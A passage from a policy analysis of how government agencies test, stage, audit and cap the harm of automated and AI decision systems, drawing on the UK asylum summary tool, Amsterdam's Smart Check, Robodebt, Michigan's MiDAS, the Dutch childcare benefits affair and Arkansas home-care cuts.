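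With 334 cases in one group and 95 in the other, the Home Office could not have detected a small change in decision quality. If 5% of decisions were wrong without the tool, an experiment of that size would reliably detect an increase only if the tool raised the error rate to about 13%. The Home Office also checked the quality of only a sample of the decisions. It reported that the tool did not appear to affect quality either way, which is true of the cases it checked but doesn't show that the tool is harmless.

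These comparisons work only if the agency measures its officials' error rate as carefully as the system's. The officials' rate may be much higher than anyone assumes. *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, a polemical blog post by therandomarchivist, quotes figures from the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and judged 37 of them "likely to be incorrect" because the file held too little evidence. If the team chose the files at random, that suggests a rate between about 65% and 88%, allowing for the small sample. A file with too little evidence may still belong to a genuine refugee, and the review covered no refusals. Still, if a tool only keeps decisions as good as before, they may remain poor.

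The inspector's office also calculated that 54% of decisions met the upper quality grades in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. This eight-point gap between two measurements of the same staff is larger than most improvements an agency would hope to get from software. The agency should settle on a scoring method before it compares anything.

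### When experts disagree about the right answer

Some questions have a clear answer, such as whether an applicant's income is below a limit, but others don't. Amsterdam admitted that its staff interpreted "worthy of investigation" subjectively, and the outcome of about a quarter of American disability claims depends on which examiner decides them. In such programs, the past decision in the file is one official's opinion.

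An agency can have two experts judge each test file separately, without seeing the system's output, and ask a third to review the files they disagree on. If this settles 800 of 1,000 files, the agency can count the system's errors on those 800. On the other 200, neither answer counts as an error, but the agency can still check whether the system decides them more harshly for some groups and whether it sends them to a person. A scoring guide describing what each grade requires will help experts agree more often.

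The experts' accuracy limits what the agency can measure. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system will appear to make errors in 1% of cases, ten times the limit of one per 1,000. The agency can correct some of the key's mistakes by having the experts recheck every case where the system and the key disagree, but this won't catch cases where both give the same wrong answer.

Successful appeals give the agency another partial source of answers. These answers cover only people who appealed, and a judge may have seen evidence that didn't exist when the examiner decided.

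### From old files to every office

A system can pass a test on old files and still fail once staff and the public depend on it. Agencies can find different kinds of failure by testing in stages, and the early stages put nobody at risk.

Testing an AI system on closed cases is inexpensive, and an agency can deliberately include rare situations and repeat the test on each new version. The main weakness is that a system can score well by copying officials' old mistakes. Closed cases also contain little about people whom the old process never examined. If officials investigated only applications that looked suspicious, the files won't show which of the others had problems.

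Next, the system runs in the background on current cases while officials decide them as usual, without seeing its output. The agency can then see how well the system handles current forms, bad scans and missing pages. For the disability records tool, a program could flag pages that examiners cite in their decisions but that are missing from the tool's summaries, since these are likely omissions. An expert would have to read some files in full to find documents that both the examiner and the tool overlooked.

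Amsterdam ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones. The city reweighted the training data, and most of the gap disappeared.

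This stage doesn't reveal any effect the system has on people. Examiners can't come to rely on summaries they can't see, and applicants don't yet change what they write in response to the system.

In a limited pilot from June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the adjusted model to screen all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The city had wanted fewer investigations that found more problems, but the pilot led to more investigations, which found problems about as often as before. The city shelved the project in November.

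Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra investigations came from a threshold that was too low for a population with so few problem cases. The city could easily have raised it. Lighthouse Reports has no simple explanation for the reversed bias. The city also couldn't compare the model with the old screening, because the model had replaced it completely. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it would have known whether they did better than the model over the same three months.

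A pilot also has to use the system the way the agency will use it later. In the asylum pilot, specialists checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before decision-makers saw the rest. The finding that decision quality held up therefore applies to the tool combined with specialist checks, and the reported saving of 23 minutes per case doesn't account for the specialists' time. The department also chose the two offices because they were available. Its pilot phases lasted eight weeks each, which may be too short, since the effects of risk scores on judges in Travis County vanished within two months.

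**Staged expansion.** To find errors too rare to show up in a pilot, an agency can add offices in steps and audit a random sample at each step. If experts audit 300 cases at the first step, 1,000 at the second and 3,000 at the third without finding an error, the agency has ruled out error rates above 1%, then 0.23%, then 0.07%. These samples can be combined only if the system stays the same. If the agency chooses the order of the offices at random, those still waiting also serve as a comparison group. How many people the system may affect at each step is a question about limiting harm.

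Giving a tool to more users doesn't show how well it works unless someone audits its output. The Home Office gave the summary tool to caseworkers in April 2026, although its evaluation had recommended monitoring the early stages closely. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October investigation by the digital rights organization Open Rights Group, found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries the tool produced from April to July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. According to Illingworth, 45 of the 203 summaries that the department checked (22%) had failed. If those 203 were a random sample, the true rate was probably between 17% and 28%, so chance doesn't explain the rise from the pilot's 9%. Stricter checking might explain part of it.

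According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations, and that trained caseworkers make the decisions. But when asked in April how the department kept faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, the minister in charge had answered that the tool follows the "human in the loop" principle (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*), which helps only if caseworkers notice the faults.

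### Testing the staff along with the software

Reviewers both fix and add errors, so an agency can't work out the final error rate by testing the software alone. It also has to measure how often its own staff catch the software's errors and how often they wrongly override correct results. The Home Office relied on interviews to find out whether staff had become too dependent on the summaries. None of the people it interviewed felt that the tool had influenced their decisions, but interviews can't rule out influence that people didn't notice.

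Ordinary cases contain too few errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, 1,000 reviews include about ten errors. If the reviewers catch five of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The agency therefore has to plant errors in the test files, as it would to check reviewers at work. It should spread them over many reviewers, because results from only five volunteers would mostly reflect those individuals. If every tenth file contains an error, reviewers may also be more alert than they would be at work, so the test probably overstates their catch rate slightly.

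*NIST's Measure*, part of a handbook that NIST is now revising, advises agencies and companies to set acceptable limits, test under realistic conditions that nobody has optimized, and record how the test differed from real use. NIST (2025) also reported on the first pilot of ARIA, an approach that combines tests of the model alone, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and field tests in which people use it in realistic situations. A NIST official said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal previously unknown effects.

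NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers agencies a four-stage procedure for designing their own tests, starting from what the organization wants to find out. It is still a draft, and public comments closed on October 6. This guidance is voluntary, so an agency can comply with M-25-21 without following any of it.

### Can anyone measure the accuracy of open-ended text?

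Relins and Birks think general-purpose AI raises a more basic problem than sample size, because the rule of three requires someone to decide whether each output is an error. This is possible for a face match, where the task defines what counts as right, but a summary of a witness statement has no such definition. Two good summaries can use different words and choose different details, and a summary can reach a sound conclusion through bad reasoning. Whether a summary is fit for use depends on its facts, completeness, framing and relevance, and how much each matters depends on the reader and the decision. They conclude that accuracy "cannot be quantified over unbounded outputs."

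They also conclude that results from one setting transfer poorly to another, so an agency has no body of earlier findings to rely on. They add that requiring expert evaluation before deployment doesn't help, because experts have no agreed criteria or methods for evaluating these systems.

One reply is that an agency only needs to know how often a general-purpose model fails at one task, such as summarizing disability files for examiners, not how accurate the model is overall. The agency can fix the instructions, accept only that kind of file, require a page reference for each statement and block other uses. Relins and Birks reject this argument. They say a system built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose "however narrow its packaged task appears," because the model's biases and its fluent excuses come with it. They are right that narrowing the task removes none of those faults,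 but it does limit what the agency has to measure, and a fault that affects claimants should show up in the outputs for that task.

The agency can then score the parts of the output separately:

1. Does each statement match the page it cites?
2. Does the summary contain every item on a list of important evidence that experts drew up from the full file before they saw it?
3. Do readers who don't know the claimant's ethnicity find the wording fair, and does the wording change if only the claimant's name changes?
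4. Does an examiner who has the summary reach the same decision as one who has read the whole file?

The last check matters because a summary can pass the others and still mislead. It also avoids much of the difficulty of defining a good summary, since the agency compares decisions instead of prose. The experiment on debt cases in Los Angeles worked similarly, with each legal requirement scored separately against correct answers that people had established beforehand.

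Measuring open-ended text this way is possible but expensive. If an expert needs eight hours to read one disability file, 300 files take 2,400 hours, or about $96,000 at $40 an hour, and finding no omissions would rule out only omission rates above 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would cost ten times as much. Another AI could do much of the grading, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who automate grading tend to drift toward measuring whatever a machine can easily score. It tells them to check the grader against human judgments on a representative sample.

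The objection is still partly right. Testers find only the kinds of error they look for, so a clean result gives no upper bound on harms that nobody thought of. The agency also has to pay for much of the testing again whenever the vendor replaces the model.

### A pause in policing

Relins and Birks recommend that police forces stop deploying general-purpose AI in their operations until researchers have developed evaluation methods for particular policing tasks and published findings on how the systems behave in those tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence is good enough. It could also demand new tests when a model changes, and withdraw its approval. Relins and Birks would prefer that a force build a narrow tool for the job where it can.

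Their best argument for a pause is that evidence that arrives after deployment changes little, because an agency finds it hard to stop using a tool once staff depend on it and ministers have promised savings. The asylum tool fits that pattern, since it reached caseworkers before the department had published a larger evaluation.

But they also call the standard that would end the pause "concrete and achievable." If experts can establish whether a system is fit for one policing task, they can measure its accuracy well enough for that task. The claim that accuracy can't be quantified must therefore be about these systems in general or about today's methods, and can't mean that testing is hopeless.

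The pause would also be hard to lift if it covered every kind of use. Relins and Birks say that each deployment has to generate its own evidence under operational conditions, which a force can't do if it may not deploy anything. Old files and background runs can supply some of the evidence without affecting anyone, but they can't show how officers behave with a summary in front of them. That requires small trials, which a pause should allow.

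It makes more sense to hold back each use of an AI tool until that use has passed the previous stage of testing. A police force could run a summary tool on closed burglary files this month, because no victim or suspect would be affected. It should not let officers use the same tool to decide which reports of child abuse to follow up until tests on several thousand such reports have shown how often its summaries leave out signs of danger.

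## How do failures of automated government decisions become severe?

The errors behind the worst failures of automated government programs were mostly ordinary, such as spreading a year's income evenly over the year or mishandling a diagnosis. An official could make the same mistakes, but usually in one file at a time, while a program can repeat them across many files.

Suppose 100 officials decide 1,000 cases each in a year, and each gets 2% wrong independently of the others. They make about 2,000 errors a year, and the total is rarely below 1,900 or above 2,100. Now suppose software decides all 100,000 cases, and each year there is a 2% chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong. The long-run average is still 2,000 errors a year, but they all come in one year out of 50 on average, when 100,000 people get a wrong decision. Statisticians call such errors *correlated*, because if one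 case is wrong, the others probably are too.

Scattered errors are also easier to escape, because a claimant who applies again may get a different official, while reapplying to an automated system leads to the same software. But one correction to the software fixes every later case, whereas nobody can correct 100 officials at once. Officials also make the same error when they all follow the same bad instruction.

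Courts, auditors or official inquiries have examined four severe failures. In each, the system seriously harmed many people and ran for a long time before anyone stopped it, and much of the harm was irreversible.

| Failure | People | Harm to each | How long it ran | What a refund couldn't restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | About 433,000 | An unlawful debt, on average about A$4,100 | July 2015 to November 2019 | Lives and mental health |
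| MiDAS, Michigan | About 40,000 | A fraud finding, with penalties of up to four times the sum | October 2013 to summer 2015 | Credit records, homes |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | More than 40,000 parents | Repayment of whole years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros | About 2005 to 2019 | Marriages, careers, childhoods |
| Home care, Arkansas | Nearly half of about 8,000 | Fewer hours of help at home | January 2016 to 2018 | Months without enough care |

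### Robodebt: an average that became a debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office has only the total that an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared it with what the person had reported.

A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming benefits, then lose the job and claim for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights makes it look as if the student had A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) notes that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, so officials should have seen the problem.

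The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of data for years without causing this harm. According to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a 2017 report by Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, and could require employers to supply records. For 2016–17 the department planned 783,000 reviews. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 letters a week, so it was starting about as many reviews in a week as it used to do in a year.

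It could do this only by making the people under suspicion do the investigating. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a law blog post, reproduces the commission's overview. Recipients had to account for earnings up to five years back, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. If someone didn't respond, the department calculated a debt from their averaged income and could add a 10% penalty. By late January 2017 this method had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

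IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. That is true, but keeping people involved would not have been enough on its own. From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff applied the same method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, relying on the tax data whenever a person didn't reply. The process before that had protected people because an official found out what had happened before demanding money.

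### Would a test have caught it?

A check of whether the software followed its rules would have found little wrong with the method. Glenn did roughly that check in 2017 and concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". This conclusion is almost uninformative, because the system's main defect was acting on too little information.

The department could have run a better test using its years of closed files, in which staff had established what people really earned each fortnight. It could have applied the averaging method to a few hundred of them and counted how many of the resulting debts were false. Only about 40% of people made contact during the pilots, which was itself a warning. The commission found that the department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating those pilots or testing the online screens on the people who would have to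 use them. The first online release covered 1,000 cases. If the department had stopped there to investigate, the online system could have harmed at most that many people.

### Five years of warnings

Officials were warned about Robodebt's main fault before it started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later left out averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

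Some of this was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared of corrupt conduct four other people, including the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. The commission didn't refer the two officials for prosecution because key admissions can't be used in a criminal trial.

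Glenn's report therefore rested partly on false information, and ministers cited it for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Meanwhile, some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won on the ground that an average can't prove a debt. The department obeyed each ruling in the individual case but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier to do because the tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the method wasn't permissible, and nobody asked for a final version. The government's top legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, gave similar advice in September 2019, while a case was pending in the Federal Court. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts that November.

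An appeal system can work correctly for everyone who uses it and still fail to stop a fault. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, tribunal members could cancel the debt in the case before them but could not stop the debt letters. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies tell their senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

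### What the refunds left out

The government promised to cancel the debts, at least A$1.763 billion, and to refund about A$751 million it had collected from some 381,000 people. A class action settlement added A$112 million in 2021. According to SBS News, about 45% of those who received a share got less than A$100.

The judge who approved that settlement saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission made public thousands of documents that undermined that view, and the claimants went back to court. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, wrote that by 2017 it was certainly clear that the debts had no proper legal basis.

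The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The last individual payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

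### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. A federal appeals court summarized the claimants' account of how the system worked in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019). When an employer's records didn't match a claim, the program could spread a worker's pay evenly over a three-month quarter, much as Robodebt later did over a year. It then sent a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If someone didn't answer within ten days, the state could automatically record them as having committed fraud.

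At the time, Michigan law allowed a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum, and the state could take wages and tax refunds to collect it. People who first learned of the accusation when the state took money from their paychecks had usually missed the deadline to appeal, and some people went bankrupt.

The audit that found 93% of the fully automated accusations wrong came after the damage was done. A small test could have revealed the problem earlier. If an investigator had properly checked ten randomly chosen accusations, there would have been a better than 99% chance of finding at least seven false. Involving staff did not solve the problem, since the accusations they took part in were often wrong too.

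Workers and their union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency ended fully automated fraud findings that summer. It later refunded about $21 million. After the state's highest court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, Michigan settled a class action for $20 million in 2022, about nine years after the launch.

### The Netherlands: a harsh rule and a biased model

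In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials did most of the damage themselves. The tax administration paid parents an advance toward childcare and checked their papers afterward. Its officials interpreted the law to mean that parents lost the whole year's benefit if they couldn't document part of the costs or had failed to pay a small contribution. A parent who couldn't document a few hundred euros of costs could therefore owe more than ten thousand. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

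Software affected which families had to go through these checks. From 2013 a model trained on past cases scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials weren't told why an application had scored high, yet the parent had to prove the suspicion wrong.

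A test comparing how often the model flagged Dutch and foreign applicants would probably have exposed that bias, but it would have missed the all-or-nothing rule, which wasn't in the model. To find that rule, someone would have had to follow a few flagged families through to the final bill and ask whether it was reasonable.

In 2017 the national ombudsman criticized the tax administration's treatment of about 230 families, and one of the administration's own lawyers advised that it had acted unlawfully and should pay compensation. The advice didn't reach parliament until 2020. That December a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned a month later.

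Each recognized victim receives at least €30,000, and the total cost is billions of euros. Some parents had already lost jobs, homes or marriages. Authorities had placed more than 2,000 children of affected families outside the home, according to Statistics Netherlands. The agency later compared these families with similar ones and did not find that the affair had made child protection measures more likely, so it is unclear how many of the separations the debts caused.

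### Arkansas: a nurse who couldn't change the answer

Arkansas pays for helpers who bathe, dress and feed people with severe disabilities at home. Until January 2016, a nurse visited each person and judged how many hours of help they needed. After that, the nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but a formula used the answers to put the person in a group, which fixed their hours. Colin Lecher's 2018 investigation for The Verge described a woman with cerebral palsy whose help fell from 56 hours a week to 32. In another case, an assessor recorded that a person with an amputated foot had no foot problems.

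Nearly half of the people in the program lost hours, and many others gained some. A cut wasn't necessarily an error, since nurses had judged similar people differently and the state wanted consistency. But the litigation revealed that a contractor's software mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. An overall accuracy figure could easily have hidden this error, because most people in the program had other conditions. Testing the software on a few invented patients for each diagnosis and checking the results against the formula's specification would have caught it.

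The nurses in Arkansas could see that a patient needed more help but couldn't approve it. Patients could appeal, but a federal judge found in 2016 that the state's notices didn't adequately explain the cuts. In May 2018 a state court struck down the rule because Arkansas hadn't properly notified the public before adopting it, and the state later moved to another assessment system. Most people's remedy was a new assessment, which couldn't replace the baths, meals and turns in bed they had missed. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban list worsened health and preventable death among the harms of badly used benefits algorithms. De Liban represented the Arkansas patients in court.

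### Most of these systems would not count as AI

M-25-21 binds only US federal agencies, so it couldn't have applied to any of these programs. It might cover a federal agency that built the same systems, because all four did at least one thing that the Office of Management and Budget lists as a presumed high-impact use. The list includes allocating care under public insurance, detecting benefit fraud, and deciding continued eligibility and penalties in benefit programs.

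But the list applies only to AI, and OMB excludes software that only follows written rules. That exclusion plainly covers Robodebt, which matched records, divided a number and sent a letter. After the royal commission reported, the Australian AI researcher Anton van den Hengel made the same distinction in defense of AI, calling the scheme "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale" (Bushell-Embling 2023, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*).

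MiDAS's rules for treating a missing answer as fraud would be excluded too, though a component that had learned to detect fraud from past data would count. The Arkansas software is harder to classify. It applied fixed rules, but researchers had derived the groups partly from statistics on how much care patients used. OMB says no system is too simple to qualify, so a patient's lawyer could argue that the formula was a statistical model. An agency would probably answer that people had written down every step. Only the Dutch risk model clearly counts as AI, but an agency could still argue that an official's check, rather than the score, was the principal basis for the decision.

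So a federal agency could build something like Robodebt without following any of the seven minimum practices, though other laws would limit it. Since 1988, federal law has generally required agencies that match computer records to verify the information independently before cutting someone's benefits, and to give the person a chance to contest the finding. Australia removed a similar step. But the U.S. law has exceptions, including for some uses of tax data, and it doesn't address testing or a fail-safe.

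Canada's directive would have covered all four systems, since it includes rule-based software. The EU AI Act is closer to the American approach. It defines AI by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules people have written. The EU's data protection law fills much of that gap, since its limits on automated decisions apply whatever the technique. Australia's policy on government AI also defines AI by inference, so it probably wouldn't cover Robodebt. The royal commission had avoided the problem by writing about "automation". It proposed a legal framework for all automated government services, with public access to business rules as well as algorithms, and a body to audit them.

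A threshold based on what a decision does to people, as in Canada, would leave out harmless spreadsheets and still cover a formula that creates debts. That would answer one argument for the exclusion, which is that a memorandum covering every formula in every spreadsheet would create too much paperwork for agencies. Another argument is that anyone can read a written rule, whereas nobody can read a language model's reasons off its weights. But lawyers read Robodebt's rule and objected to it before the launch, and that didn't help the people it harmed.

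### When the system is a language model

In June 2025, ProPublica described a failure that year at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) involving a language model. A software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used the model to identify contracts the VA could do without. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as unnecessary and valued about 1,100 at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

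ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since canceled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. The engineer admitted there were mistakes and said nobody should simply do what the code recommended. VA staff reviewed contracts before canceling them, so the model's errors may not have caused those cancellations. A short test would have shown the fault, since the correct values are in a public database. Nobody has established how many patients the cancellations affected. The harm was probably far smaller than in the four older cases, partly because of the staff review and partly because an agency can sign a canceled contract again.

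The British asylum summaries are more worrying, although their known failure rates (9% in the Home Office's published pilot and higher in its later checks) are far below MiDAS's 93%. Robodebt made the same mistake in every file, so journalists and lawyers could compare a few letters and work out the formula. A language model may leave a threat out of one interview summary and confuse two dates in another. These errors look unrelated, like an official's, but many may share a cause, such as a tendency to drop details that an applicant mentions only once. Rejected applicants may never learn that a summary omitted something, and an appeal may come too late for those the government has already sent back to a dangerous country.

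## How can an agency limit the harm a failure can do?

Some faults will get through no matter how carefully an agency tests a system and trains its reviewers, so the agency also has to decide how many people a fault may reach before somebody stops the system.

### What the rules say about failure

M-25-21 requires a fail-safe that minimizes "the risk of significant harm", but only where one is practicable and fits existing practices. The second condition is odd, because an agency that has never built a fail-safe could argue that its practice is to do without one.

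Agencies have a firmer duty to stop using AI that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. One commenter on the 2024 memorandum doubted that the White House could order agencies to stop using a tool. OMB (2024) replied by citing two federal laws, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act.

But an agency that has completed all seven practices can keep running a tool that wrongly refuses people until someone decides the tool isn't "performing at an appropriate level". The Office of Management and Budget set no deadline for that decision.

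The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), is more explicit about severity. It is meant to minimize the "probability and consequences of failures". A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. These limits restrict what a faulty weapon can hit, whatever the fault is. They come closer to a severity limit than anything in M-25-21, but commanders choose them for each use. The directive also has a senior research official oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but doesn't set any. The White House wants the Pentagon to review the directive every year from now on, which would give it regular chances to add some.

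None of these texts sets a ceiling on harm, so an agency that wants one has to work it out for itself.

### How many people a fault reaches

The calculation needs three numbers:

people harmed = decisions per day × error rate × days until someone stops the fault

If a fault makes a system get 2% of its 5,000 daily decisions wrong, and the agency audits the system once a month, the fault can harm 5,000 × 0.02 × 30 = 3,000 people before the next audit. That assumes the fault starts just after an audit; one that starts at a random time will harm about half as many on average. The harm continues until the system stops, so if managers take a week to act on the audit, the worst case rises to 3,700.

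To keep the number of wrong decisions below 300, the agency could detect the fault within three days, make only 500 decisions a day, or make 1,000 decisions a day and audit them every 15 days. Faster detection takes more staff. If 2% of decisions are wrong, auditors who check 50 random decisions a day have a 95% chance of finding at least one error within three days. At an hour per decision, that takes about seven people.

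The weak point of this calculation is the 2%, because it comes from tests that may have used unrepresentative cases or a model the vendor has since replaced. An agency can avoid relying on those tests by assuming that every decision could be wrong. It can then let at most 300 decisions take effect between checks. At 5,000 decisions a day, that means a check every 25 minutes of a seven-hour working day.

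The checks themselves can be small. Suppose the agency releases decisions in batches of 300 and examines ten random ones from each batch before it releases the next. If every decision is wrong, the first one examined shows it. If half are wrong, the chance that all ten look fine is about one in 1,000. If only 2% are wrong, a sample finds an error in about 18% of batches, so the agency needs five or six batches on average to notice, and by then the fault has harmed about 33 people. For an error rate p, the average number harmed is

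300 × p / (1 − (1 − p)^10)

which rises from about 30 for very rare errors to 300 when every decision is wrong. Whatever p is, the chance of harming more than 300 people stays below about one in 1,000, provided the checkers recognize every error they see. The agency would examine about 167 decisions a day, which at half an hour each is work for 12 people.

If a system makes scattered mistakes in 2% of cases, stopping at the first error would halt it about three times a day, which is too often. If the agency stops only when a sample contains two errors, scattered mistakes will halt the system about once every four working days, while a fault that affects half of all decisions will still halt it 99% of the time. However, a small fault will run for longer before the system stops.

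An agency could base the ceiling on how many decisions it can correct quickly. Ten officials who each need an hour to redo a decision can correct 350 in a week, so with a ceiling of 300, nobody would wait much longer than a week once the agency had found the fault. The ceiling should be lower for decisions that could stop people's incomes, since those mistakes could lead to evictions, while a late appointment letter is only a nuisance.

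### Fewer decisions, or later ones

*Volume caps* limit how many decisions take effect in a given period. Robodebt's first online release had something like a cap, covering 1,000 cases, but the department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. A cap protects people only if somebody has to justify raising it, so raising one should require a written audit of the cases decided so far.

Caps also fail when the agency counts the wrong thing. If three programs use the same vendor's model and each has a cap of 300 people, a faulty update can harm 900 people between checks. One change to a letter template counts as a single decision but can misinform everyone who gets the letter.

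A *delayed effect* gives the agency time to find a mistake before it does harm. US rules generally require states to give people at least ten days' notice before ending their Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. People who ask for a hearing in time generally keep their coverage until the case is decided. If the 5,000 decisions in the earlier example took effect ten days after they were made, a failure could do harm for 20 days instead of 30 before the monthly audit, and the worst case would fall from 3,000 people harmed to 2,000. If the agency caught the failure within three days, nobody would be harmed.

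Delaying a correct decision to stop payments costs money. If a program pays $40 a day, a ten-day delay costs $400 for each person who no longer qualifies. Where the law doesn't set the notice period, the agency can make the delay only as long as its checks take, and a two-day delay would cost $80. The delay is useless if nobody checks anything during it, or if the notice goes to an online account that the person no longer opens, as happened in Michigan. Delaying approvals makes no sense, because a person who qualifies gains nothing from waiting.

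### Defaults and spending ceilings

A *default* determines what happens when a system can't reach an answer. During the pandemic, federal policy guaranteed that people already on Medicaid would keep their coverage. According to KFF Health News' *Medicaid To Be Reinstated For Nearly 500,000 People Mistakenly Removed*, that policy lapsed in April 2023, and states began checking whether tens of millions of people still qualified.

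States had to try to renew people's Medicaid coverage automatically from data they already held, such as wage records. Becker's *Medicaid coverage to be reinstated for 500,000 people improperly disenrolled* explains that some state systems calculated eligibility for the whole family instead of each person. Children often qualify at incomes that are too high for their parents, so this error removed many children who should have kept their coverage. *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023), a press release from CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, reports that this happened even when the state had information showing that the person was still eligible.

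CMS alerted the states on August 30, about five months after the checks resumed. Nearly 500,000 people had lost coverage by mistake, or roughly 3,300 a day. If someone had found the fault after two weeks, it would have affected about 47,000 people, though this is a rough estimate because the states did not all start at the same time.

With a different default, people would have kept their coverage unless the state had confirmed that they no longer qualified. The program would then also pay for some people who had stopped qualifying. If 1,000 people don't return a form, 200 of them are ineligible, and coverage costs $400 a month per person, the state spends $80,000 a month on those 200 to keep the other 800 insured.

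A default of this kind doesn't catch a system that is confident and wrong, because nothing triggers it. It also doesn't help new applicants, who have no benefit to continue. Supplemental Security Income, an American program for people with disabilities and low incomes, can pay new applicants for up to six months while their claim is pending if their condition is very likely to qualify. It doesn't ask for the money back if it later decides that they aren't disabled. Without a rule like that, a generous default can leave people in debt.

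*Spending ceilings* can limit a payment program by transaction and by day, just as government purchase cards have a limit per purchase and another per month. The usual way around such limits is to split a large purchase into small ones. Federal rules forbid employees to do this, and a program needs the same check, for example on the total it sends to one bank account. Ceilings can also hold up legitimate payments in emergencies. Disaster payments after a hurricane could reach a daily limit by noon, so someone must be available to raise it within the hour.

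A ceiling can also limit what a system takes from one person. The Social Security Administration recovers overpayments by withholding money from monthly checks. In 2024, it cut the default share it withholds from 100% to 10%, and in 2025 it raised the share to 50%. If the agency wrongly claims a $6,000 debt from a worker who gets $1,500 a month, the worker loses $150 in the first month at 10%, $750 at 50% and the whole check at 100%. The lower rate gives the worker more time to object before the rent is at risk. But if the debt is real, recovering it takes 40 months at 10% and eight months at 50%.

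### Noticing a fault and stopping it

An alarm on the refusal rate costs almost nothing to run. If a program decides 5,000 claims a day and normally refuses 30%, chance alone typically moves the daily number of refusals about 32 above or below 1,500. An alarm set at three times that distance goes off at about 1,600 refusals. A fault that wrongly refuses another 2% of claimants adds 100 refusals a day, so the alarm will probably go off within about two days. Real refusal rates also change with the season and the economy, so the agency will get more false alarms unless it sets a higher threshold.

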